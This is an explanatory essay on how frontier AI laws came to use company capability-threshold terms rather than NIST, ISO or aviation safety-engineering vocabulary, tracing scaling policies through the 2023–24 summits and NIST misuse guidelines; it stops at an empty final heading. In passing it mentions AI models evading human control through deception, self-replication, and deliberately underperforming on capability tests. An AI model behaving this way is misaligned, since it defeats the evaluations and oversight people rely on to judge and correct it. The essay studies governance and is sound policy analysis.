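# Why frontier AI laws use AI companies' terms more than those of standards bodies and safety engineers

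## Four ways to describe the risk from an AI model

Frontier AI laws govern the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which companies and legislators call frontier models. US state laws, such as California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), identify these models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. SB 53 requires large developers to write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have similar laws, and a Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act gives similar tasks to the companies that sign it.

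AI companies and the evaluators close to them set out the pattern for such a document in 2023. Standards bodies already had terms for managing risk in any organisation and, by the end of that year, for AI in particular. Safety engineers had terms developed through work on aircraft, reactors and medical devices. Legislators mostly passed over these older terms, though some of the laws cite standards and one early Californian bill began with the language of hazards.

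Suppose a new model might help a novice, someone with basic technical training and no experience of weapons work, make a biological weapon. A developer could describe this danger with a capability threshold, an entry in a risk management system, a hazard analysis or a safety case.

### The company threshold

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted such thresholds in nine of the twelve company safety frameworks published by the end of 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks.

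OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, which a model reaches when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares the model's help with what the same person could have done using the tools of 2021. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches this threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it applies security controls during development. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole process without people.

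Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar line, which gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a basic technical background. Anthropic lists its existing protections next to it, including classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

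The developer writes down an ability, the tests for it and the safeguards required if a model has it. Companies set different thresholds. Microsoft's four levels depend partly on the education of the person the model helps. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", which is closer to a statement of risk. None of these thresholds is defined in precise quantities. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's text leaves unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

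### The entry in a risk management system

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, starts from risk instead of ability. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The framework divides risk management into four functions, which *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks down into outcomes that a developer should be able to document.

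For the biological example, the developer would begin under Map by recording who is likely to use the model and for what, how much risk the developer is willing to bear, and the likelihood and magnitude of the harm. Under Measure, it would test the model, record which risks it cannot measure, and demonstrate that the residual risk (whatever remains after the safeguards) stays within its tolerance. Under Manage, it would decide whether to go ahead, choose between mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting the risk, and document what remains. Govern applies throughout and covers the procedures, the training and the executives who answer for the decisions.

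NIST later wrote an entry for almost exactly this danger. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion volume on generative AI, puts help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons first in a list of twelve risks. Its suggested actions include a test plan drawn up before work on a highly capable model begins, minimum thresholds for a "go/no-go" decision on deployment, and a plan to halt. A reader might well mistake these actions for part of a company framework.

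Unlike the companies, NIST names no level of ability at which the answer becomes "no-go". It also limited the volume to risks for which evidence already existed, leaving out speculative ones from future systems. The studies it relied on in 2024 had found that models gave little help beyond what a search engine offered. A company setting a capability threshold, by contrast, describes an ability before any model has it. METR records that soon afterwards OpenAI judged its deep research system, without safeguards, to be close to giving novices meaningful help.

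The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how safe its product must be. Under ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the developer would carry out a risk assessment, a risk treatment (the measures that change the risk) and an assessment of the system's impact, repeat them in operation, and put all of this through internal audit and management review. The biological danger would be one item in that cycle. The standard is for organisations of any size that provide or use AI, and it "avoids specific guidance on management processes". Conformity is therefore evidence about the company's conduct, and only indirectly about the model. The two systems are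 compatible enough that NIST has drawn up a table matching its own outcomes with the ISO/IEC clauses.

### The hazard analysis

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the states and events through which a system could cause harm. Aviation has some of the most developed methods, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes several in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on showing that an airliner's systems are safe. Engineers first list what each system does and classify the ways it could go wrong by how bad the effects would be. They can then work upwards from a broken component to its effects on the aircraft, or use a fault tree to work downwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that would produce it.

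In a fault tree for the biological example, the top event would be "a novice makes a usable weapon with the model's help". The steps beneath it must all happen. Someone with the intention must get access to the model, through the product or through stolen weights. The safeguards must fail. The help must be good enough to remove a real obstacle, and the person must then complete the physical work without anyone stopping it. The probability of the top event is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the earlier ones having happened.

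If two safeguards each fail once in a hundred attempts, and fail independently, they fail together once in ten thousand. If the same trick defeats both, they fail together once in a hundred. The FAA therefore expects a separate analysis of whether events that engineers have treated as independent really are independent.

A capability threshold describes only one branch of the tree, the quality of the help. The company's safeguards belong to another branch. The remaining branches concern people and institutions outside the company and are much harder to fill in. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of company frameworks with international risk standards, reports that researchers have so far done little to explore how well such techniques apply to frontier models.

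### The safety case

A safety case is an argument in which a developer uses evidence to show, step by step, why its system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. It normally draws on a hazard analysis, which is a search for ways the system could cause harm.

Here the conclusion might be that offering this model to the public, through this product and with these safeguards, does not make a catastrophic biological attack significantly more likely. The developer would divide that claim into smaller ones, such as that the safeguards stop nearly all dangerous requests, that security measures make the weights hard to steal, and that staff would notice if the safeguards or the security began to fail. The developer would support each claim with evidence, such as the results of attempts to break the safeguards, and state the assumptions behind it. A reviewer can then challenge a specific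 claim, piece of evidence or assumption. That is difficult when the developer only lists its safeguards, because a list does not show why they should be enough.

In practice the vocabularies overlap. Anthropic now recommends that any developer whose model crosses the novice threshold make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, which is close to a safety case under another name. But this is a recommendation to the whole industry, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic does not commit to such recommendations unilaterally, though it does commit to keeping its present protections at this threshold.

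### One in a billion

The standards and the engineering methods share the idea that risk has two parts, severity and probability. A rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can both be tolerable, and a frequent disaster is not. Aviation turns this into a scale. The FAA classifies each "failure condition", meaning a state of the aircraft that one or more failures bring about, and ties a maximum probability to each class:

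| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

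The last row gives the famous rate of one event per billion flight hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about one event in 114,155 years of continuous operation, the figure that Ziosi and colleagues compare with the companies' thresholds.

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to all accidents together. In the 1960s, the British authorities who certified Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them. A single failure condition at the limit would occur about once in 114,155 years of continuous flight, but an aircraft with a hundred of them would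 suffer a catastrophe about once in 1,142 years. The FAA adds that the numbers are not targets for accident rates, and that a design can meet them and still fail certification, for example if a single fault could bring the aircraft down.

Even with these qualifications, the aviation table differs sharply from the novice threshold, "can meaningfully help a novice", which contains no probability. Turning that threshold into a risk would require knowing how many people would try, what share of them would succeed because of the model, and how many people would die. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that company thresholds are connected to risk only implicitly, and outsiders cannot tell whether the same tier represents the same level of risk in biology and in cybersecurity. In the aviation table, "catastrophic" has the same limit whichever system fails.

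The companies have reasonable grounds for not stating the risk as a probability. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because the understanding of these risks is still developing. There is also no record of novices using AI assistance from which to estimate a rate, and malicious people, unlike worn components, adapt to safeguards. Aviation rules don't always require a probability either. The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rule because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead, but the regulator chose those substitutes, not the manufacturers.

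### Word, concept and power to decide

A law can take over three things from a vocabulary: a term, a concept, and the power to decide what the concept requires. For example, the term "capability threshold" expresses the concept that safeguards must change once a model can do certain things. Whoever sets the threshold and rules on whether a model has crossed it holds the power.

Under company frameworks, the company keeps that power. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, it was applying its own definition to its own test results. In aviation, by contrast, a federal rule requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", FAA guidance puts a number on that phrase, and FAA officials decide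 whether the manufacturer has shown that it complies.

A law can adopt the companies' concept without using their word for it or leaving them the power to set the thresholds. SB 53 uses both the word "thresholds" and the concept. Its text, which METR reproduces, refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which leaves the company to set them. The European Code of Practice uses a different term, "systemic risk tiers", for much the same concept. Signatories define the tiers themselves, but the tiers must be measurable, be based on model capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

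A law can use the companies' terms without letting the companies decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by having a regulator set the thresholds. A law written entirely in NIST's terms could also leave a developer as free as SB 53 does, because NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no outside guideline exists, NIST expects organisations to define a reasonable tolerance for themselves. Each of the laws and proposals from 2023 to 2026 therefore has to be judged on all three counts.

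The candidate explanations for the legislators' choice are these:

- timing: the company frameworks were at hand when drafting began;
- the pacing problem: technology changes faster than the laws and standards meant to govern it;
- first drafts: later texts built on the wording of earlier ones;
- summit diplomacy: governments had already endorsed the companies' approach at international meetings;
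- missing standards: no finished standard dealt with frontier models;
- technical fit: capability thresholds suit general-purpose models better than the older methods do;
- industry influence: companies pressed for duties that matched what they were already doing.

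## The 2023 and 2024 summits: how company scaling policies became government text

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary promises that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made to the Biden administration in July 2023 about models more powerful than any then available. The companies promised to "red-team" their models, or attack them to find weaknesses, and to check especially whether the models could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, had cyber capabilities or could "self-replicate". They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, report publicly on what their models could do, and adopt shared standards, for which the White House gave NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as an example.

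This list already includes most of the dangers in later company frameworks. But the commitments contain no capability thresholds, because no company said which test result would stop it from training or releasing a model. The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", which suggests that both sides expected laws to replace them.

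### Scaling policies, September 2023

The link between a test result and a duty to stop came mainly from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (26 September 2023) describes a policy with five components. "Scaling" here means making models more capable through more computation or better methods and tools.

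- Limits: the observations about dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe.
- Protections: the safeguards needed to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: the tests that would give early warning of a limit.
- Response: a readiness to pause if the safeguards can't keep up.
- Accountability: ways for outsiders to check that the developer does all this.

METR attached a separate consequence to each missing safeguard against biological weapons. If a developer could not prevent every user from getting the model's help with a weapon, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it could not secure the weights against theft, it would have to stop developing models capable of giving such help.

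Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect a week earlier, on 19 September. Anthropic credited the underlying framework to Christiano and ARC Evals, and acknowledged "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic put its own Claude 2 at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements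 for a model's level.

Part of what I have been calling developer vocabulary began as government safety vocabulary. Anthropic modelled its levels "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories handle more dangerous organisms with stricter containment. Anthropic pointed out that the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, while the higher AI levels would cover systems that nobody had built. It therefore defined only the levels it expected to need soon, and promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model. US officials wrote the biosafety levels, but Anthropic wrote the AI levels itself and decided which one applied to its own model.

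A Californian legislator was using the idea of responsible scaling before Anthropic published its policy. On 13 September, *TIME* reported that state senator Scott Wiener was proposing SB 294, a bill on advanced AI. His office announced in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that the bill would require AI labs "to practice responsible scaling". Developers would disclose which risks they tested for, what they would do if they saw signs of danger, and when they would consider it dangerous to add new capabilities. A reviewing body would assess these plans and carry out audits. SB 294 was an "intent bill", which states aims without full legal text. Wiener's office had consulted ARC about it, and Christiano endorsed it in the same announcement: "By requiring such policies California can hold labs accountable".

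ARC was therefore advising a company and a legislator at about the same time. METR's page opens by mentioning consultations with "several parties", and a footnote there links to Wiener's announcement, Anthropic's policy and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary.

### The British request

Donelan's department was preparing the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Formal talks with other countries and "a number of frontier AI organisations" began on 4 September, about eight weeks before the summit, according to the parliamentary record at Parallel Parliament (2023). The objectives for discussion in the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) included measures that individual organisations should take. They also mentioned "the development of new standards", but as a subject for research collaboration, and officials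 expected the standards themselves to come later.

In September Donelan asked the companies to publish their safety policies. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety: companies AI safety policies* (2023) lists the same seven firms that had made the White House commitments in July, and the nine headings under which they were to answer. The first heading is "Responsible capability scaling". Six others cover promises from the July commitments, and the British government added two more, on monitoring misuse and on controlling training data. AJ Bell's *UK tech secretary aims for deal over AI safety 'smoke alarm'* reported that Donelan wanted the summit to produce "some agreement with companies" on capability scaling, which she usually compared to a smoke alarm.

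The companies' answers appeared on 27 October. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* called responsible capability scaling "a new framework" that several companies were "already putting into action", but only Anthropic had such a policy. OpenAI had not yet published its planned "Risk-Informed Development Policy", Microsoft referred to OpenAI's plan, and Google DeepMind was still preparing its own. *AI Safety Policies*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, scored six of the companies against 42 practices that the government had recommended. Anthropic met 82% and Meta 48%.

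The claim that governments copied industry practice needs qualifying, because in October 2023 there was hardly any to copy. The British government took an approach that Anthropic had published a month earlier and asked Anthropic's competitors to explain how they would do the same. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's reply to the request, said the company was "heartened" by the government's support and wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Having promised to pause, Anthropic had an obvious interest in its rivals making the same promise, though it may also have believed that the promise makes everyone safer.

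Not everyone who worried about catastrophic risk thought the nine headings were enough. Nate Soares, in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), considered most of them reasonable but missed a request for independent risk assessment. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that has long warned of such risks.)

### What British officials changed

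Alongside the companies' answers, the UK government published its own guide to good policies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Its section on capability scaling has much the same structure as METR's proposal. In both, a company sets thresholds in advance, attaches safeguards to each, prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready, and lets outsiders verify what it does.

The officials replaced Anthropic's central term, "capability thresholds", with "risk thresholds", meaning limits on the risk a company accepts, such as the risk that a model significantly increases cyberattacks. The company would then link each limit to dangerous capabilities and to test results specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had crossed it. Because tests were unreliable, the officials also advised setting some thresholds low,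 so that a company would act before its model reached the dangerous ones.

They also brought in older risk-management terms. After applying its safeguards, a company would assess the "residual risk". It might use "risk acceptance criteria", such as accepting a risk only once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a test used in British health and safety law. The company would tell government authorities when a model met a threshold, and again before deployment. METR's page, by contrast, mentions telling state authorities only when a developer keeps scaling despite the danger because it considers its rivals even more dangerous.

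The British text did include terms from standards bodies and safety engineering, but only as options and under a heading that came from the scaling policies. Anthropic had committed to pause, but officials recommended only that companies prepare to pause. They added that the guide was not government policy and that companies "will be best placed to determine" the practices' applicability, which left almost all of the power to decide with the companies.

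### Campos's objection

On 25 October, two days before the British guide appeared, Simeon Campos attacked the whole approach in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). Campos had spent about ten months working on AI standards in European and international bodies, and several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, particularly nuclear power. He compared METR's components with ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management. He matched METR's limits to ISO's risk criteria, protections and evaluation to risk analysis and evaluation, response to risk treatment, and accountability to monitoring and reporting. He thought ISO's version of each was more complete, or at least no worse.

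His main complaint, which Ziosi and colleagues also made two years later, was that the companies' thresholds do not state a level of risk. Campos wanted an explicit limit, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. Anthropic had written that a level 3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the outside world, and Campos objected that this could mean one in ten or one in a thousand. Nuclear regulators set numerical limits. In the US, for example, a reactor design must keep the theoretical frequency of core damage to one in 10,000 years.

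Campos also objected to the lack of a systematic search for risks. Companies would test only for the dangers they had already thought of, while nuclear accidents had often surprised the engineers. He also objected to METR's exception for a developer that continues scaling because its competitors are worse. He called this the "white knight clause" and thought any company would probably see itself as the white knight. Anthropic had included only a weakened version of the exception.

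He thought the tests and threat descriptions were worth keeping inside an ordinary risk-management framework. He suggested renaming the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and stating prominently that they were not a recommendation for law. Independent forecasters and risk experts could estimate, for example, the annual chance that a particular country would steal a level 3 model. Without these changes, he predicted, companies would promote a weak version and policymakers would accept it because they could not measure the difference.

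Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that he agreed the existing policies were insufficient but thought Campos had missed the real disagreement, which was about what would happen next. Hubinger expected that putting scaling policies into law would make better laws easier to pass, since AI's growing economic effects would keep creating opportunities to legislate. Campos expected dangerous models to arrive before that could happen. Hubinger had already argued, in *RSPs are pauses done right*, that campaigners for a pause in AI development lacked a coherent policy and that scaling policies were a concrete one. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano's more modest defence, argued that good policies could greatly reduce risk but that voluntary ones were no substitute for regulation.

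METR revised its page on responsible scaling policies on 26 October. An earlier version, preserved as *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, had called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. The revised text described them as a first step for companies, "rather than designed for policymakers". METR explained that readers had worried it was offering them in place of regulation. The new description is a little hard to reconcile with Christiano's support, a month earlier, for a bill requiring such policies. The British government published its guide on 27 October.

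Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR frame its proposal and is married to Anthropic's president, gave the fullest later defence in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He presented the capability threshold as a conditional promise that if a model has the capability, the safeguards must be ready. People who disagree about whether or when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on the conditional, and someone who expects no such model loses little by accepting it. This explains rather well why the idea appealed to politicians who did not want to slow down AI, but it leaves open Campos's question about how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

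On that question I think Campos was right, and none of the replies supplied a number.

ISO 31000 would not have supplied one either, because, like NIST's framework, it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it may take. Under a summit text based on it, the companies would have answered better questions about risk but still set their own limits. Campos conceded that most people working on European standards considered the ISO documents weak, and that risk experts from fields such as medical devices considered them extremely weak.

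### From Bletchley to Seoul

Donelan opened the summit by inviting developers to discuss "responsible, risk-informed capability scaling", according to the UK Government's *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*. The phrase happens to combine the name of Anthropic's policy with that of OpenAI's unpublished one. The UK Government's *AISS Chair Statement* records that at Bletchley several countries and the developers agreed instead to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Donelan later told the House of Commons not to underestimate this achievement, and also took credit for getting the companies' policies published, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

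OpenAI published its policy in December 2023 under a new name, the Preparedness Framework. Under the first version, OpenAI would rate each model's risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards. Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024, a few days before the next summit, in Seoul.

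At the Seoul summit in 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a further summit in France in early 2025. Only three of them already had one. The table compares the wording at each stage, using the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) for Seoul.

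| Subject | September 2023 | British guide, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Anthropic: "capability thresholds" | "risk thresholds", "linked to dangerous capabilities" | Thresholds at which severe risks are "deemed intolerable" | Kept, but restated as risk |
| Safeguards | Anthropic: "more stringent" measures at each level | "specific additional mitigations" at each threshold | Steps "to ensure thresholds are not surpassed" | Kept, with less detail |
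| Stopping | Anthropic: "commit to pause the scaling" | "Make preparations to pause" | "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" | Softened, then restored for extreme cases |
| Acceptable risk | METR: no stated level | "as low as reasonably practicable", as an option | Whatever falls short of "intolerable" | Added, without a number |
| Role of government | METR: "third-party critique" | "Inform relevant government authorities" | Input from "home governments as appropriate" | Added, then softened |

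The Seoul summit text dropped the word "scaling" and used "intolerable", a risk-management term, but the underlying concept remained and the companies kept the power to decide. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, describes the thresholds as those at which each company would deem a risk intolerable.

Governments tried to claim some of that power on the summit's last day, when 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including a common view of when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without safeguards, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But the nations agreed only to work on thresholds, while the companies had a deadline for publishing their own. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, and by December 2025, twelve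 of the twenty had published frameworks, by METR's count.

### Why the existing draft won

A summit favours whoever already has a text, because its date is fixed and its hosts need signatures from companies they cannot compel. The quickest way to get those signatures is to start from a text that at least one company has accepted and adjust it until the others will sign. Each summit can then set the deadline for the next step, as the Seoul summit did for the one in France.

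The dates and wording fit this account well. Anthropic's policy used ARC's outline, the British guide used it again, and the text agreed at Seoul kept its main elements. None of the government texts names its drafters, so it is impossible to tell who wrote which sentence. But the changes governments made are visible. They mostly concern the language of risk and the role of public authorities, and they left the basic design unchanged.

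NIST's framework and ISO 31000 were also ready, so having a text ready can't be the whole explanation. The scaling policies were the first to address a narrower question, which was what a developer should do about a dangerous model that does not exist yet. British officials said that best practices "have not yet been established" for frontier AI, and described capability scaling as specifically developed for it. They probably saw the scaling policies as a draft for the government text and the older documents as useful background.

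Summit diplomacy explains even less about where the idea came from. Wiener was not hosting a summit, and his office was already writing about responsible scaling before Anthropic's policy took effect. His office and Anthropic demonstrably both received advice from ARC, and METR's footnote suggests that the British government was part of the same discussions. The summits turned an idea from a small group of evaluators and one company into a promise by sixteen companies.

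Most AI companies got this text from governments, which also complicates the explanation that industry influence put it there. Anthropic is the exception, and it openly wanted others to copy its approach. In the October 2024 revision of its scaling policy, it wrote that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

By then researchers were using the summit's headings to think about law. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) took the nine practices from the British guide, starting with responsible capability scaling, and asked how specific a legal requirement each should become. They recommended beginning with broad principles under close oversight and moving towards detailed rules as regulators gained expertise. They assumed that developers were best placed to invent safety practices and that developers' incentives did not match the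 public interest. Meanwhile, in California, supporters of Wiener's next bill, SB 1047, argued that it merely wrote the companies' own promises into law.

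## NIST and ISO standards: what existed in 2023 and 2024, and which laws cited them

When Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, standards bodies had already published several documents he could cite, and the bill did refer to NIST guidance. NIST had released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, eight months before Anthropic's first scaling policy. Several states have since written that framework or an ISO standard into law, mostly in laws governing AI that an employer, a bank or a power company uses for a particular purpose. Laws on frontier models also mention outside standards, but in general terms and in a minor role.

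### What a drafter could have cited

Some researchers wanted a standard for catastrophic AI risk before NIST had finished its framework. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) offered NIST advice on systems that could cause society-wide disasters.

The published framework has little on this subject, but it does include a rule for when to stop. NIST wrote that when a system presents an unacceptable risk, for example because "catastrophic risks are present", its development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk. METR and Anthropic therefore added to an existing duty to pause, by tying it to abilities that a developer can test for to tell when the duty applies. NIST offered no such test. It also admitted that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some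 contexts while people still struggle to specify how much AI risk is tolerable.

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 23894, the first of their two AI standards, in February 2023. It applies ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard that Campos preferred to the scaling policies, to AI. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 23894 chooses its own risk criteria, which it uses to judge how significant a risk is. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it should consider beforehand how to define and measure likelihood and consequences, keep the measurements consistent, and treat several risks that occur together. ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, followed in December 2023. Neither standard lists the dangers specific to frontier models.

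More specific guidance came from outside the standards bodies. In November 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Barrett and Hendrycks, published a "profile" for general-purpose models. A profile adapts NIST's framework to one kind of system or setting. The Berkeley profile follows NIST's four functions and adds advice on testing for hazardous capabilities. A later version covers models that deliberately underperform in those tests. The profile had no official standing, and a legislator who cited it would have been relying on academics.

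The table lists the main documents in order of publication, including three that NIST produced later on the orders of President Biden.

| Document | Date | Frontier dangers named | Threshold | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | January 2023 | "Catastrophic risks", without examples | Left to the organisation | When the risk is unacceptable |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | February 2023 | None | Left to the organisation, as risk criteria | No fixed rule |
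| Berkeley profile | November 2023, revised January 2025 | Hazardous capabilities, manipulation and deception | Left to the developer | As in NIST's framework |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | None | Left to the organisation | No fixed rule |
| NIST Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | July 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Minimum thresholds of the developer's choosing | A "go/no-go" decision and a plan to halt |
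| NIST misuse guidelines (AI 800-1), first draft | July 2024 | The same weapons, cyberattacks, deception | One for each threat, of the developer's choosing | When the risk from theft or deployment exceeds the threshold |
| NIST misuse guidelines, second draft | January 2025 | The same weapons, cyberattacks | Replaced by matching safeguards to capabilities | When the developer cannot prevent unauthorised access |

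NIST and ISO set no risk limits in these documents, so a law that cited them would still have left the developer to decide how much risk was acceptable.

### Executive Order 14110 and the misuse guidelines

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three days after the British government published its guide to company safety policies. The order introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were substantially lowering the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for non-experts, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Company safety frameworks address much the same dangers.

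The order gave NIST 270 days to write a generative AI companion to its framework, and guidelines to help developers of dual-use foundation models test them and manage their risks. It also required companies training the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government, using NIST's guidance once it existed. NIST's advice to frontier developers would therefore have had some legal effect.

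NIST met the deadline, publishing the Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order. The draft had called the first risk "CBRN Information", for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) urged NIST to write "CBRN Capabilities" instead, and to recommend safeguards for every stage from before training until after release. The final version called the risk "CBRN Information or Capabilities". This small change brought the profile closer to the companies' descriptions of the danger, which cover what a model can do as well as the facts it can repeat.

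The guidelines on misuse went much further. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to work on advanced models, wrote the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). Under this draft, the developer of a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon would begin with a "threat profile" describing the novice, the task and the abilities that would help. The developer would estimate the harm from a successful attack, how often people might attempt one, and how much the model would improve on existing tools. It would then set the level of risk it considered unacceptable, taking the model's benefits into account.

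Before training a model, the developer would predict its abilities from those of existing models and combine the prediction with the probability that somebody would steal the model. If the result exceeded the threshold, the developer should "adjust or halt further development". Before release, outside experts would try to get past the safeguards, and the developer would consider leaving a safety margin for methods attackers might discover later.

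This procedure met part of Campos's objection to the scaling policies because it required the developer to consider probability as well as ability, but it still contained no number. NIST acknowledged that the relationship between a measured ability and the risk of actual harm is often unclear, since an attacker may also need laboratories, materials and a way to deliver the weapon.

NIST had taken some of its material from the companies. In its notes, it cited the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a start-up, in connection with lists of threat profiles. For advice on monitoring misuse, it cited the policies that six companies had published for the Bletchley summit. So by mid-2024, a legislator could not avoid the companies' ideas by turning to NIST.

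The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), no longer asked developers to set a risk threshold for each threat. Instead, it asked them to match the abilities they expected in a model with the safeguards those abilities would require. This is the central idea of a scaling policy, but without a threshold fixed in advance. NIST also weakened its advice on releasing a model whose risk the developer could not manage. The first draft included cancelling the release as an option, while the second mentioned only modifying or delaying it. NIST kept the advice to halt development if the developer could not protect a model that had to remain confidential.

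In other respects the second draft was closer to a conventional risk assessment. NIST asked developers to estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat, and added long appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

Groups with different aims were pleased with the changes. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy campaigned for stronger safety legislation, and its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also welcomed several changes that matched its earlier advice. These statements are weak evidence that industry pressure removed the thresholds, but they show that both sides thought the guidelines worth influencing.

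NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025, and *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, his first day back in office. NIST appears never to have published a final version of the draft.

### Where the work stands in late 2026

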